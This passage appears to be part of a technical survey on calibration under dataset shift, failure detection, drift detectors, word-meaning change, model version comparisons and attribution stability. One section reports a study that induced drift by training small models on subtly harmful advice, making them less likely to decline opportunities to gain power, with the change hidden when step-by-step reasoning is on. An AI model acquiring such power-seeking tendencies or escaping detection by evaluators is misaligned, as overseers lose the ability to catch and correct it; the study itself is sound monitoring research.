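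On clean whole images, average accuracy was 84% and average ECE was below 0.04. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34% and ECE rose above 0.2 for 15 of the 16 encoders, nearly always because they were overconfident. Calibration on clean images also didn't help in choosing an encoder for cloudy ones, since the rank correlation between clean and cloudy ECE was only 0.07. That estimate is imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the clean-image ranking also did not hold under noise and blur.

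The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, so some of those pictures are impossible to classify, but a calibrated system would report low confidence on them. Motion blur is a milder test, and at its third level accuracy was still 66% and 13 of the 16 encoders had an ECE below 0.2. How much accuracy and calibration suffer therefore depends heavily on the kind of shift.

Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs, under every type and strength of shift. At the third level of cloud, their average ECE was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the encoders trained on photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite and aerial encoders' output changes too little when the image gets worse, so the classifier on top does not lower its confidence. The evidence is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, is a clear exception.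 Its output also changed little, but it was the least overconfident of all.

### Which repairs helped

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, did not reduce the satellite encoders' average expected calibration error (ECE) under cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five classifiers helped a little when the shift was of medium strength. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions gradually stopped improving accuracy on the rest as the shift grew stronger.

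The results are more encouraging in Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* The team trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as a different hospital's scanner, a different way of staining tissue or photographs from new locations. Several repairs helped:

- Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of images, gave better calibration than training from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data.
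- For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the data used for recalibration gave the best results under shift. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary images was a good amount. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shifted data.
- Combining three models also helped, especially when the team recalibrated each one before averaging their predictions. Here the texture pictures often made calibration worse.
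- Two training techniques that discourage extreme confidence, label smoothing and entropy regularisation, worked well together for models that received no later recalibration.

Methods that improved calibration under data shift often made it worse on familiar data. A hospital that rarely changes its scanners might reasonably decide against using such methods.

The two studies combined models in different ways, which may explain why they seem to disagree about combining them. Lehmann and colleagues' five classifiers all received the same numbers from one encoder, so if the encoder missed the effect of a cloud, all five missed it. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks, which are less likely to all miss the same effect. Lehmann and colleagues also did not retrain their encoders or try the texture pictures, so either might still help with satellite images.

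### FD-Shifts: one scale for spotting failures

Researchers in several fields try to detect when a classifier is wrong, but for years they tested their methods differently. Some tested whether a score separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar data. Others tested whether it picked out unusual inputs, even though a classifier can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) introduces a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that compares these methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC falls when the classifier makes fewer errors or when its confidence scores rank correct answers above errors more reliably.

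It helps to count both a classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence scores separate right from wrong answers, as a comparison of ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout shows. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with parts switched off at random and averages the results. On a standard image test with 100 classes, ConfidNet was better at separating right from wrong answers. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073, so its users would meet fewer undetected errors.

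FD-Shifts covers blurred or noisy images, new varieties of familiar classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and entirely new classes. The classifier always fails on images from new classes, because none of its labels is right. In tests with new classes, the benchmark leaves out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the score reflects how well a method detects the new classes.

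The simplest method, which uses the highest probability the classifier gives to any class, with or without dropout, did best overall. It was best or close to best on familiar data and on every shift except new classes. Specialised detectors had an advantage mainly when the new images were very different from the training data. However, rounding can easily make the simple method less reliable. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so very confident predictions can all round to exactly 1 and can then no longer be ranked. For one accurate classifier, switching from 64-bit to standard 32-bit numbers reduced the chance that a wrong answer received lower confidence than a right one from 95% to 86%.

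The design assumes that the test shifts resemble those a system will encounter in use. If they do not, the ranking of methods may not hold, and a company would need labelled examples of its own shift to check. AURC also weights every level of coverage equally. A company that always passes 5% of its mail to staff should compare methods by their risk at 95% coverage, because the method with the best AURC may not have the lowest risk at that level.

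### ShiftBench: certify each group or abstain

A good average score can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. *ShiftBench* (Salian, 2026) presents a procedure that checks each group, or cohort, separately. It takes a trained classifier, labelled calibration data and a description of the new data. For each cohort, it either certifies that the positive predictive value is high enough or abstains. The positive predictive value is the share of positive verdicts that are right, such as the 86% of filter A's flags that are attacks. The procedure also limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate across all the cohorts.

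Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, describes a simpler certificate that shows how such a decision can work. It limits the error rate among the predictions an image classifier keeps:

1. Before looking at any calibration labels, the tester fixes a list of candidate rules, each of which keeps predictions above some level of confidence.
2. For each rule, the tester counts the calibration images it keeps and the errors among them.
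3. From these counts, a statistical formula gives an upper limit on the rule's true error rate. The limit is stricter when there are many rules, because one of them might look good by luck.
4. If at least one rule has an upper limit below the target, the tester certifies the one that keeps the most images. Otherwise the result is "not certified".

Gogulapati tested 315 rules together at 95% confidence. With that many rules, certifying that one has an error rate below 5% requires it to keep at least 171 calibration images, even if it makes no errors on them. With 1,000 calibration images, the best rule kept 85% of the test images, and 2% of those were wrong. With 250, some confidence scores yielded no rule that could be certified at the 5% target. All of this assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images.

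Covariate shift breaks that assumption, but importance weighting can sometimes correct for it. Suppose 90% of the emails a filter flags are in English and 10% are in Spanish, and the filter is right about 90% of the English ones and 60% of the Spanish ones. Overall, 87% of its flags are right. If half the flagged emails will soon be in Spanish, the tester can give each Spanish example a weight of 5 and each English one a weight of 5/9, which yields the correct new figure of 75%. This works only if the calibration data include flagged Spanish emails and the filter is still right about 60% of such emails. If attackers start writing better Spanish, a certificate based on the old 60% may be false, and the tester won't be able to tell from the calculation.

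Salian tested nine methods on 38 real datasets. There were no false certificates in 19,600 trials in which the true value was exactly at the certification threshold, where it is easiest to certify by mistake. This supports the procedure's reliability when its assumptions hold, but it may also mean that the methods are very cautious and refuse many cohorts that deserve a certificate. According to the *ShiftBench* abstract, one popular tool, weighted conformal prediction, may certify too readily if testers use its lower bound directly as a test of positive predictive value.

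*Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies a cautious method for issuing similar certificates. When the method had to estimate the weights from data, it needed far more examples than when it knew the true weights, and it certified nothing on the one real workload. A later estimate suggested that no rule could have met the requirements on that workload, so the refusals were probably correct.

### The smallest harmful shift

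Certificates are for a particular change that the tester can describe. When nobody knows what will change, a company can instead decide how much error it can tolerate and work out how small a shift would exceed it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability in this way, which has nothing to do with rewording:

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\{D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) : E_Q[R]\ge y\}$$

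P is the current distribution of cases, Q is a possible future one, R is the cost of a case and y is the limit on average cost. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The formula identifies the Q closest to P for which the average cost reaches y.

Suppose two new filters, C and D, both have an error rate of 5% on mail that is 90% English and 10% Spanish, and the company can accept anything below 10%:

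| | Errors on English mail | Errors on Spanish mail | Share of Spanish mail at which errors reach 10% | Smallest harmful shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter C | 1% | 41% | 22.5% | 0.07 |
| Filter D | 4% | 14% | 60% | 0.75 |

Filter D is much less vulnerable to a change in the mix of languages, although an ordinary accuracy test would show no difference. Namkoong and colleagues give a similar example from health policy. Two models that predicted whether people used healthcare were almost equally accurate on 2015 data, but their performance diverged sharply in later years.

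The measure covers only shifts that make existing kinds of cases more or less common. If the company begins to receive mail in Polish, or if filter D's errors on Spanish mail rise because attackers adapt, the 0.75 no longer applies. The choice of categories also matters, because comparing languages won't reveal a weakness that affects, say, invoices in both. High cost limits are hard to test because reaching them depends on rare and very costly cases. Namkoong and colleagues prove that beyond a certain point every method needs much more data. Halving the error of an estimate normally takes four times as much data, but beyond that point it takes more.

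### Language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab asked 13 language-model judges to state the probability that another model's answer was correct. The answers came from eight domains, including maths, coding and summarising. They fitted an adjustment to a judge's confidence in one domain and used it in another, which gave 1,176 combinations.

In the main set of 448, covering eight small judges, the average Brier score before any adjustment was 0.414. That is much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%. The table shows the effect of several repairs:

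| Repair | Average Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from all the other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Platt scaling is a more flexible version of temperature scaling that can also shift all the scores up or down. Adjustments fitted to 16 labels from the new domain worked better than any fitted elsewhere. But even the best average score is barely below 0.25, so the adjustments mostly reduced the judges' extreme overconfidence and added little information about which answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, scored 0.232 before adjustment. Platt scaling fitted elsewhere made its score 0.052 worse, while fitting it to 16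 new labels made the score 0.052 better.

The difference in a judge's accuracy between two domains did not predict well whether an adjustment would transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

Afrin and Shihab also created artificial shifts to see which repairs worked on which type of shift. Importance weighting improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 under a strong covariate shift, and a correction for label shift improved it from 0.233 to 0.214 when only the share of right answers changed. No repair helped under pure concept shift. On the real domains, importance weighting made no difference because the questions in a maths test and a summarising test share almost no words, which left nothing to reweight. The label-shift correction made results worse about half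 the time. With only 40 items per domain, the results for individual judges are rough, but the overall pattern fits the theory.

### Malware over thirty months

Unlike a language-model judge, which can move to a new domain in a single step, malware detectors face constant change because attackers adapt and ordinary apps evolve. Herzog and colleagues tested ten Android malware detectors and several variants on 30 months of apps, from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps, which for most detectors were the apps they had been least sure about. Counting the variants and the different ways of scoring confidence, they compared 16 versions.

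The researchers measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that gets flagged. Filters A and B would score 71% and 78% on F1 even though their accuracy is the same. Every version lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. On three older datasets, where they ran five of the methods, F1 mostly stayed level or rose, so it does not always decline steadily.

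DRMD, the best detector, was not the best at ranking its verdicts by confidence. None of the 16 versions placed more than 31% of a month's errors among its 400 least confident verdicts, compared with 12% for 400 verdicts chosen at random. One version was wrong on 17% of the verdicts in its most confident 1%, about twice the overall error rate. Confidence rankings can also get worse while detection improves. On one of the older datasets, a detector's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, but the chance that it was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a right one fell from 76% to 46%, slightly worse than random.

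Abstaining on uncertain apps lowered F1 on the remaining ones for nine of the 16 versions. For one detector, F1 fell by 13.3 points with one confidence score and rose by 4.1 with another, although the predictions were identical. The score that raised F1 was worse at ranking errors. F1 does not count harmless apps that are correctly passed, but it falls when malware the detector had caught is referred to an analyst. A confidence score that mostly refers apps judged harmless therefore looks better. Analysts may still catch the malware among the apps they receive, so a lower F1 does not mean that more malware gets through. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

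## Detecting semantic drift over time

The Android malware detectors scored lower each month, but a falling score does not show what has changed. Semantic drift can affect the meanings of words, the rule that links inputs to labels, or a system's response to unchanged inputs. A test for one of these can miss the other two.

### Three changes and three checks

Suppose a company has stored 500 emails from last year, along with their labels and the filter's outputs. It can compare how people use particular words in the old and new mail, ask staff to relabel the stored emails, or run them through the filter again.

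| What changed | Word use in old and new mail | Stored emails, labelled again | Stored emails, filtered again |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wallet" used to mean a leather one and now mostly means a payment app. | Different | Same | Same |
| The company has decided that aggressive marketing counts as phishing. | Same | Different | Same |
| The supplier has updated the filter, which now blocks calendar invitations. | Same | Same | Different |

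Only one check detects each change. The marketing decision is a case of concept shift, so examining the mail or the filter's behaviour won't reveal it. A positive result doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, since the filter may classify emails about payment apps correctly.

### How a drift detector works

A detector that monitors the mail itself might work like this:

1. The company chooses a reference window, a period whose data serve as the standard. It takes 1,000 emails from January and compares 200 new ones with them each week.
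2. It turns every email into a representation that a program can compare, such as the number of links, the filter's confidence or an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists.
3. It calculates a distance between the January emails and the new ones.
4. It estimates the null distribution, the range of distances that chance alone would produce. One way is to mix all 1,200 emails, split them at random into groups of 1,000 and 200, calculate the distance again, and repeat this several hundred times.
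5. It sets an alarm threshold. At 5%, the detector raises an alarm if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

A common distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$MMD^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here k is a similarity score for two emails, x and x′ are old emails, y and y′ are new ones, and the bars denote averages. If nothing has changed, old and new emails resemble each other as much as emails within each group do, and the result is close to zero.

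According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), such a test can give different results for different representations. For example, a detector that only counts words won't detect the new meaning of "wallet" if the word is as frequent as before. The number of shuffles also affects the false alarm rate. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), a test with a nominal 5% threshold raised false alarms 7% of the time with 200 shuffles and 10% with 50.

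### False alarms, missed changes and delay

Scoring a detector requires some data streams that change at a known time and control streams that don't change. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, a miss is a change the detector never flags, and the delay is the time from a change to the first alarm after it.

A detector that checks the mail weekly at a 5% threshold will raise an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year, even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. In the table, weekly results are independent, distances follow a bell curve, and the drift raises the distances by two standard deviations.

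| Threshold | False alarms a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average number of checks to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 93% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 41% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 7.3 |

If the company tests ten unrelated features separately each week at a 5% threshold, it will get at least one false alarm in about 21 weeks of the year. A 0.1% threshold needs at least 999 shuffles, because the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can produce is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

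Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors daily for 30 simulated days on census data with 14 features. One was the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. It divides each feature into ten bands, compares the share of cases in each band, and by convention raises an alarm above 0.2. With no drift, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300. Much of this is due to the fixed threshold. For ten bands and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 people. With 14 features and batches of that size, at least one feature will exceed 0.2 almost every day.

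MMD rarely raised a false alarm but also missed nearly all the real drift, which affected only one feature, people's age. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, did best and raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days. However, both tests were probably stricter than intended, because a 5% test should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days and neither ever averaged more than 0.4. Singh reports that dividing the threshold by the number of features greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without this correction.

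A fair comparison sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several established detectors until they raised no false alarms on control streams. These detectors monitor a system's errors, so they need labels. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in a standard artificial stream. All the detectors that could be tuned also raised an alarm when only the mix of inputs had changed, which would have led a company to retrain its system for the wrong reason.

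A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them later. If it raises none on ten control streams, its true false-alarm rate per stream could be as high as about 26%. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), researchers chose a threshold that gave no false alarms on one set of controls, but it gave one false alarm when tested on ten new controls.

### Words that change meaning

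*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) describes the first shared task on detecting changes in word meaning. Many teams worked with the same texts from two periods in English, German, Latin and Swedish, and with the same 31 to 48 target words per language. They had to decide which words had gained or lost a sense, and rank the words by how much their meaning had changed.

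The organisers illustrate the difference with the word "cell":

| | Chamber | Biology | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in the earlier period | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Uses in the later period | 4 | 11 | 18 |

"Cell" gained the phone sense, so it counts as changed. For the ranking, the organisers compared the shares of each sense in the two periods using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when no sense occurs in both periods. The distance for "cell" is 0.60. The German word *Eintagsfliege*, a mayfly or a passing fad, scored 0.66 without gaining or losing a sense, because its two main senses changed so much in frequency.

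Annotators judged how closely pairs of uses were related, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical), and a program used these judgments to group the uses into senses. This took about 100,000 judgments and 1,000 hours of work.

Thirty-three teams took part. The best average accuracy at detecting whether words had gained or lost senses was 68.7%, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change". In Swedish, always answering "no change" scored 74.2%, higher than the overall winner's 67.7%. The best rank correlation for the degree of change was 0.527 (1 is a perfect ranking). Many systems' predictions also partly reflected word frequency, with more change predicted for rare words and for words that had become much more or less common, even though the organisers had chosen the target words to limit this effect.

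Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, argue that the benchmark is useful but covers only part of the problem. It treats meaning as a list of separate senses, although many changes are gradual, and it has only two periods, so it cannot show when a change happened. They also found errors in the texts. In 100 lines of the older Swedish text, they counted 212 words that scanning software had misread. In the English data, the phrase "without landing" is wrongly listed as an example of the noun "land". The answer key lists the German word *Seminar* as unchanged, but they see strong evidence that its meaning shifted from a university department to a course.

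The test is also very small. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 14 to 18 percentage points for accuracy in a single language. Their formula gives about 8 points for the four-language average. The winner's 11-point lead over "no change" is therefore probably real, but the top seven teams were within 5 points of each other, so their order means little.

A newer dataset fixes some of these faults. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, 2026) labels gained and lost senses separately over three periods, for words with both slang and standard meanings. Every system tested scored around 0.5 on macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. The systems had the most trouble with rare slang senses.

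### Passages that change while the answer stays the same

A text can also change without affecting the answer to a question about it. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) studied such changes in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, using passages from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept edited versions that still contained the answer, measured how similar each was to the text in a model's training data, and then tested eight open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

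The models' accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one model's accuracy fell from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline, so the edited passages had not become unanswerable.

The 12.5% score on yes/no questions is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Wu and colleagues removed all the questions that a model could answer without the passage, which left only the yes/no questions on which the model's default answer is wrong. A model that ignored the passage would therefore score close to zero, so the low score suggests that the model fell back on its default answer when the passage was unfamiliar. These are small models, and the result may not hold for current leading ones.

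### Why distance is an imperfect measure of meaning

Wu and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings and found the same general trend with three other embedding models. Even so, a distance between texts can be a poor guide to a change in meaning. Compare two new versions of "The payment is due on Friday", using the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both:

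| New version | Meaning | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is not due on Friday. | Opposite | 86% |
| You have to pay by Friday. | Same | 9% |

Embeddings handle paraphrases better than word counts do, but they also reflect a text's topic and vocabulary. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving its topic and vocabulary almost unchanged, so the embedding may barely move. A harmless change of style may move it further. A detector with a single distance threshold could then miss the reversal and flag the change of style.

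For one set of free-form questions, Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its embedding similarity to the reference answer was above 0.6. An answer that added "not" to the right explanation might still pass.

Before relying on a distance measure, a tester can check it on 50 pairs of opposites and 50 pairs of paraphrases. If the distances are similar, no threshold will separate the two groups, and it may be better to compare the answers themselves.

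### Comparing versions of a model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this for two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced. They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions and checked whether the final answers matched, ignoring differences in wording. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

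| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that ran after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prime-number result was disputed because an early version of the study tested only prime numbers. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. The figures in the table come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on it, so the March version's 84% means it was doing more than guessing.

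The June version had mostly stopped working through the problem, even though the prompt asked it to. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the request for step-by-step work, the March version scored only 59.6%. The newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. The programming results illustrate the difference. The June programs were better, but added formatting marks stopped them from running. A company that fed them straight into other software would still have had a serious problem.

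Average scores hid many of the changes. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The change between versions is well above this noise floor.

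Not every comparison over time includes repeat runs. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT from month to month and found that its score on one emotion-recognition test rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. Without repeat runs, it is hard to know whether such a change comes from an update or from ordinary variation between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models at that setting. In 30 runs, one model produced about seven different texts (24% of the number of runs) and the other about three (9%). Many of these differences may be harmless, since Nicholson compared the wording and not the meaning.

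### How small a change can a test detect?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the idea of a noise floor more thoroughly. "Disposition" means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or turning down opportunities to gain more power than its task requires. For each of two tendencies, Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six wordings each, and another language model classified the answers. Another test used 35 harmful requests.

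Every model answered every question twice. The two runs should differ only by chance, and on the questions about self-interest they usually differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance.

Kaplan used this variation to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. That change equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided 5% threshold and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. It was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers, and 11 to 23 points for the harmful requests. Most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness, so adding questions would reduce it more than improving the classifier would.

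Kaplan then created drift by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, one model gave the desired answers about self-interest less often than a copy trained on correct advice. The gap was 30.4 points with step-by-step reasoning off, but only 1.2 points with it on, which was too small to detect. A company that tests a model only with reasoning on could therefore miss a large change, which users would notice if the company later turned reasoning off to save money.

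An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, the combined score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. The results show that the method can detect deliberate changes of known strength, but not how often ordinary updates cause such changes, because Kaplan did not test updates by commercial providers.

### Attributions as a warning without labels

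A company can also monitor how a model reaches its predictions. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares attributions on training data with attributions on new data. If the filter used to rely mainly on links and now relies mainly on greetings, the two sets will differ, and the company can detect this without labeling the new emails.

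The method uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input's features. *Explanation Shift* (2023) bases it on a property called efficiency, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction:

$$\sum_j S_j(x)=f(x)-E[f(X)]$$

Here $S_j(x)$ is the contribution of feature j to the prediction $f(x)$, and $E[f(X)]$ is the average prediction on a fixed set of reference data. If the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of these sums must change too, and so must the distribution of the attributions.

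Attributions can change even when the distribution of scores does not. Suppose a filter adds 3 points for a suspicious link and 3 for urgent wording. Last year half of all emails had only the link and the rest had neither. This year half have only the urgent wording and the rest have neither. The distribution of scores is the same, but the attributions have moved from links to wording. This might be an early sign that attackers have changed their methods, or the change might have no effect on accuracy.

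The method cannot detect a change in the labelling rule alone, such as the decision about aggressive marketing, because the emails and the filter stay the same. It also misses changes in features that the filter doesn't use. This prevents some false alarms, but it is a weakness if one of those features, such as the presence of a QR code, has become important.

Tests of the method may also be more controlled than real use. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* kept class proportions fixed in its main batches of real data, to separate changes in the model's reasoning from changes in class frequency. A company without labels could not do this. In practice, Shapley values are also usually approximate, so a detector's null distribution needs to include any variation that the approximation adds.

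## The stability of attributions

A company can compare attributions over time to spot signs of drift, but most people see an attribution as the reason for a single decision. For example, a filter might block an email and highlight the word "password". If the highlight moves to another word when someone fixes a typo, the filter or the method that produced the highlight may be at fault, or nothing may be wrong. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of how attribution methods calculate their scores.

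### How a method scores each word

A toy filter gives an email 2 points for "urgent" and 6 more if "verify" and "password" both appear. The email "Urgent: verify your password" scores 8, and the word "your" has no effect on the score.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each word in turn and records how far the score falls. Removing "urgent" lowers the score by 2. Removing either "verify" or "password" lowers it by 6, because neither word adds to the score without the other.

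Other methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes very slightly. A word is either present or absent, so for text the software calculates gradients on the numbers that represent each word inside the model. In the toy filter, imagine a dial for each word that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with a score of 2 × urgent + 6 × verify × password. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input, the baseline, turns all the dials to their settings in the email, and averages the gradient along the way:

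$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

Here x is the email, b is the baseline, $g_i$ is the gradient of the score for word i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the email. If the baseline is an empty email, the gradient for "verify" is 6 times the setting of the "password" dial. The gradient rises from 0 to 6, so its average is 3.

| Word | Leave-one-out | Integrated Gradients, empty baseline | Integrated Gradients, baseline containing only "password" |
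|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| verify | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| your | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| password | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 8 |

"Password" gets 6, 3 or 0 points for the same email and the same filter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar example and argue that both baselines are valid, since each compares the input with something different. With either baseline, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the email's 8 points, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 14. Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over every possible order of adding the words, match the empty-baseline column here.

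The averaging matters because the gradient at the input can be misleading. In another of Sarpong and Commey's examples, a feature raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at the input is only 0.034 because the output has levelled off.

### Measuring how much an explanation changes

One measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the attributions within a small neighbourhood of an input:

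$$SENS_{max}(x)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, and y is any input within distance r of x. If an edit changes the scores for "urgent", "verify" and "password" from (2, 3, 3) to (4, 2, 2), the distance between the two lists is √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.4. The tester tries other edits and keeps the largest result, which may still be below the true maximum. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score the filter gives would double it, even though the words would keep the same ranking.

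Top-k overlap compares only the highest-ranked features. Suppose the top three words in a long email are "urgent", "verify" and "password", and after an edit they are "verify", "password" and "link". The lists contain four different words and share two of them, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. Some papers divide the number of shared words by k instead, which gives 0.67 for the same lists. Chance overlap is high in short texts. In a six-word email, two random top-3 lists have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37.

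For images, testers often turn each attribution map into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold. They calculate intersection over union (IoU), the area in both masks divided by the area in at least one. Two masks of 100 pixels that share 60 have an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43. A low threshold produces large masks, which almost always overlap. If each covers 80% of the image, their IoU is at least 0.6.

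The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top-ranked feature changes. Unlike a wording flip, it concerns the explanation, not the answer. It is easy to understand but coarse. In the toy email, "verify" and "password" tie at 3 points under Integrated Gradients, so a tiny change could put either one on top.

### Should similar inputs have similar explanations?

All these measures count change as bad, which relies on an argument with two premises:

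1. Similar inputs deserve similar explanations.
2. These two inputs are similar.
3. Therefore, if their explanations differ, there is a fault.

The first premise has exceptions. Suppose a filter calculates one score for suspicious links and another for urgent wording, and uses whichever is higher. An email scores 5.0 for its link and 5.1 for its wording. A typo in "urgent" lowers the wording score to 4.9. The final score falls only from 5.1 to 5.0, but the link now determines it, so a faithful explanation has to switch from the wording to the link.

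Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of a common type of neural network consists of straight segments that meet at corners. Crossing a corner barely changes the prediction but can change the gradient abruptly. Researchers have used this to make tiny changes to images that substantially alter the attribution map but leave the prediction almost the same.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) question the second premise, arguing that inputs that look alike to a person can still differ for the model. When they added slight random noise to an image, the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies, and 85% with a little more noise. If the model's answer has changed, there is little reason to expect the same explanation.

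Kiourti and colleagues' alternative also requires the model's raw score for the predicted class to stay within a set distance of the original. For each test image, they trained a network to generate similar images in this sense, then averaged the distance between the attributions. They compared accurate image classifiers with deliberately undertrained ones. On one dataset, an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate classifier and fourth for the undertrained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both, which they take as evidence that it tests the attribution method rather than the classifier.

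This is a better definition of similarity, but it doesn't fully fix the argument. The generated images shown could differ from the original by up to 5 in raw score. If the scores for other classes stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150. Equal scores can also have different causes, as in the filter that uses the higher of two scores.

Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is good. A method that always highlights the first word would be perfectly stable but useless. Guided backpropagation, a method for images, has a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which its maps looked much the same after researchers replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers.

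Despite these objections, a changed explanation is still a reason to investigate when an edit preserves both the meaning and the verdict. Even if the new explanation is faithful, an employee who investigates learns that typos can change what the filter bases its verdict on.

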